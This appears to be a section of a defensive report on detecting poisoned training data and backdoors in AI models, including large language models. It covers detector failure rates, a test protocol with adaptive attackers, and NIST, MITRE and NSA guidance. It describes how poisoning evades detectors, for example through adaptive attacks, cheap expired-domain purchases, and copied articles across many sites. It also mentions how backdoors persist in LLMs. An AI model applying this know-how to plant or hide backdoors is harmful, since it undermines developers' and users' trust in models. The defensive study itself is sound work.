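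A specialised detector can fail when the defender expects the right kind of attack but the wrong amount of poison. *Prevented is Not Protected* (2026) shows this for systems that look up documents before answering a question. The attacker poisons the documents, not the training data, but the detection problem is similar. The paper tested two scores that look for contrast between the documents. When one document was poisoned, a randomly chosen poisoned set looked more suspicious than a clean one 99.9% of the time. With five poisoned documents, this fell to 46%, slightly worse than chance, presumably because the poisoned documents no longer stood out from the others. Allowing more false alarms didn't help, since even with a threshold meant to flag 20% of clean cases, no detector stopped more than 4 of 96 attacks.

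General detectors make fewer assumptions about the attack. De-Pois, which compares the suspect model with one trained from trusted data, averaged above 0.9 across four types of attack in both accuracy and F1 score, which combines precision and detection rate. A defender can infer little from either average about how well it would detect rare poison. In the million-record example, a detector that flagged nothing would be 99.975% accurate, and the original detector would have an F1 score of only 0.05 despite its 95% detection rate.

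*TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) looks for patterns shared by poisoned records in datasets of captioned pictures, without training the model that the defender wants to protect. A successful attacker can't easily avoid such patterns, because a small group of poisoned records has to push the model in the same direction often enough to change it. The method measures whether similar pictures have similar captions, how often a phrase from the caption occurs in the whole dataset, and whether the caption fits its neighbours better once a phrase is removed. It ranks the records in five ways and looks for those near the top of several rankings. It then chooses how many to remove without needing the poisoned fraction as an input.

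Across 19 combinations of attack and setting, TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4% of the poisoned records and 5.4% of the clean ones. In 13 of the 19, the attack's success measure was at most 1% after retraining. However, Li and colleagues found that some adaptive attacks defeated it and that it removed records from datasets with no poison. If its average rates held in the million-record example, it would remove about 54,000 clean records and 246 poisoned ones.

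It makes sense for most defenders to run a general detector with a high threshold on all the data and add specialised detectors for the likeliest attackers. The general detector gives some protection if the attacker profile is wrong, and its high threshold limits how much clean data is discarded. The defender should lower the threshold only for sources or subjects that the profile gives reason to suspect.

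### A test protocol

A good test has to include cases where the defender's assumptions are wrong, as well as cases where they are right. The following protocol covers the main ways a good result can mislead.

1. **Fix the detector in advance.** Choose the features, the rules and the threshold using clean data and one group of attacks. *Prevented is Not Protected* provides a good example. One of its scores ranked poisoned cases in exactly the wrong order, but the researchers did not reverse it, because that would have meant tuning the detector on the attack they were testing.
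2. **Hold out whole types of attack.** If the detector's designers used sticker backdoors, test it on clean-label or steering attacks too. New examples of the same sticker attack only show that the detector recognises that attack.
3. **Vary the attacker's knowledge.** Test attackers who know nothing about the defence, who know the type of detector, and who know everything including the threshold. Vary their knowledge of the training data and the model separately.
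4. **Include an adaptive attacker.** Let this attacker try many versions of the poison against the detector. If the defence is randomised, reveal the probabilities but not the draw. Check that the poison still works after it evades detection, since harmless poison that passes is not a successful attack.
5. **Use realistic amounts of poison, including none.** *PhreshPhish* (2025), a benchmark for detecting fraudulent websites, includes tests in which between 0.05% and 5% of the sites are fraudulent, compared with 46% in its ordinary test set. All four models performed worse as the fraudulent sites became rarer.
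6. **Report false positives on rare but honest data.** List them separately for minority dialects, unusual subjects, new suppliers and other small groups.
7. **Retrain and test for the planted behaviour.** Train on the filtered data several times and compare the results with suitable controls.

The sixth step matters because an average can hide serious damage to a small group. Suppose 2,000 of a million records are in a rare dialect and the detector flags 60% of them. This adds only 0.12 percentage points to the overall false-positive rate, but the model loses most of its examples of the dialect.

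Measuring a very low false-positive rate also takes a lot of clean data. If a detector flags none of $n$ clean test records, the true rate could be as high as about $3/n$, with 95% confidence. In the earlier example, half the flags would be correct at a false-positive rate of 0.024%. Showing that the rate is below this level would take about 12,600 clean records with no false alarms. Showing the same for a small group would take as many clean records from that group.

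For the last step, the defender should train at least four versions of the model: one on all the data, one on the filtered data, one with as many records removed at random as the filter removed, and one with all the known poison removed. Comparing the filtered and random versions shows whether the filter did more than shrink the dataset. The version without the known poison shows how often the behaviour occurs naturally. The defender can't rely on the detection rate instead, because Le and colleagues found that it poorly predicted whether a backdoor survived.

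Retraining a large language model several times is rarely affordable. For some of their experiments, Souly and colleagues resumed training a 6.9-billion-parameter model from a checkpoint halfway through and added poison for 100 to 300 steps. A defender could test a filter in the same way. They should vary how the poison is arranged between runs, because the attack needed more poisoned records when many of them appeared in the same training step. Backdoors that worked equally well at first also faded at different speeds during later clean training, so the test is worth repeating after each later stage.

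### What official guidance recommends

NIST's taxonomy has categories for the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, which give an organisation standard terms for recording the attacker it has planned for. NIST published the current edition in March 2025 and noted in June that it would correct an error in a future revision. The OECD's AI policy database still listed the 2025 edition in May 2026.

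MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains *ATLAS* (2026, version 2026.07), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. According to its entry *Poison Training Data*, poisoned data can come through a supplier or be added by an intruder who has broken into the system. An attacker profile should therefore include people who can alter stored records, as well as outsiders who submit new ones. According to PromptRiskDB, a third-party copy of the catalogue, the suggested defences include an AI bill of materials, which lists a system's components, and limits on publishing datasets and models. MITRE is also developing exercises that imitate attacks on AI systems. The initial scenarios included prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a chatbot's input (MITRE, 2026), so organisations may have to write their own poisoning exercises.

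The most detailed advice on data is in the NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with other US, Australian, New Zealand and British agencies. Version 1.0, from May 2025, appears to be the latest. The agencies recommend that organisations

- record where data came from and every later change in a signed ledger that allows additions but no alterations;
- have the person who makes a change sign it;
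- compare hashes when downloading data and discard anything that doesn't match;
- check the database's certificate before each training run, and stop the run and audit the data if the check fails;
- filter the data before every training or fine-tuning run;
- ask suppliers to certify that their data and models contain no known poison.

The agencies report that an attacker could poison some image datasets by buying about $60 worth of expired web addresses. They acknowledge that nobody can yet prescribe exact methods for filtering web-scale data, and call such filtering a "best-effort endeavor". They want developers to provide evidence, such as test results, that their filters work.

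Some of the agencies' advice needs qualification. They suggest that sudden changes in a model's performance point to an attack and gradual ones to natural drift, but the Boiling Frog attack was gradual, and a backdoor may not change ordinary performance at all. They also suggest adding clean data to outnumber a small amount of poison, but experiments by Souly and colleagues and by Clarke and colleagues show that this may not weaken a backdoor and can strengthen it.

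For web data, the agencies suggest trusting an item only if it appears on many different sites. The Pravda network copies the same articles across dozens of sites and would pass this test, so a defender should count independent owners rather than sites.

Besides the ledger of what happened to the data, an organisation needs a log of why it trusted the data. The log should include the attacker profile and its date, the version and threshold of each detector, the clean data used to set the threshold, the number of records flagged in each group, the decision about them, and the results of retraining. If the defence is randomised, the log should also include the random draw, and nobody who supplies data should be able to read it.
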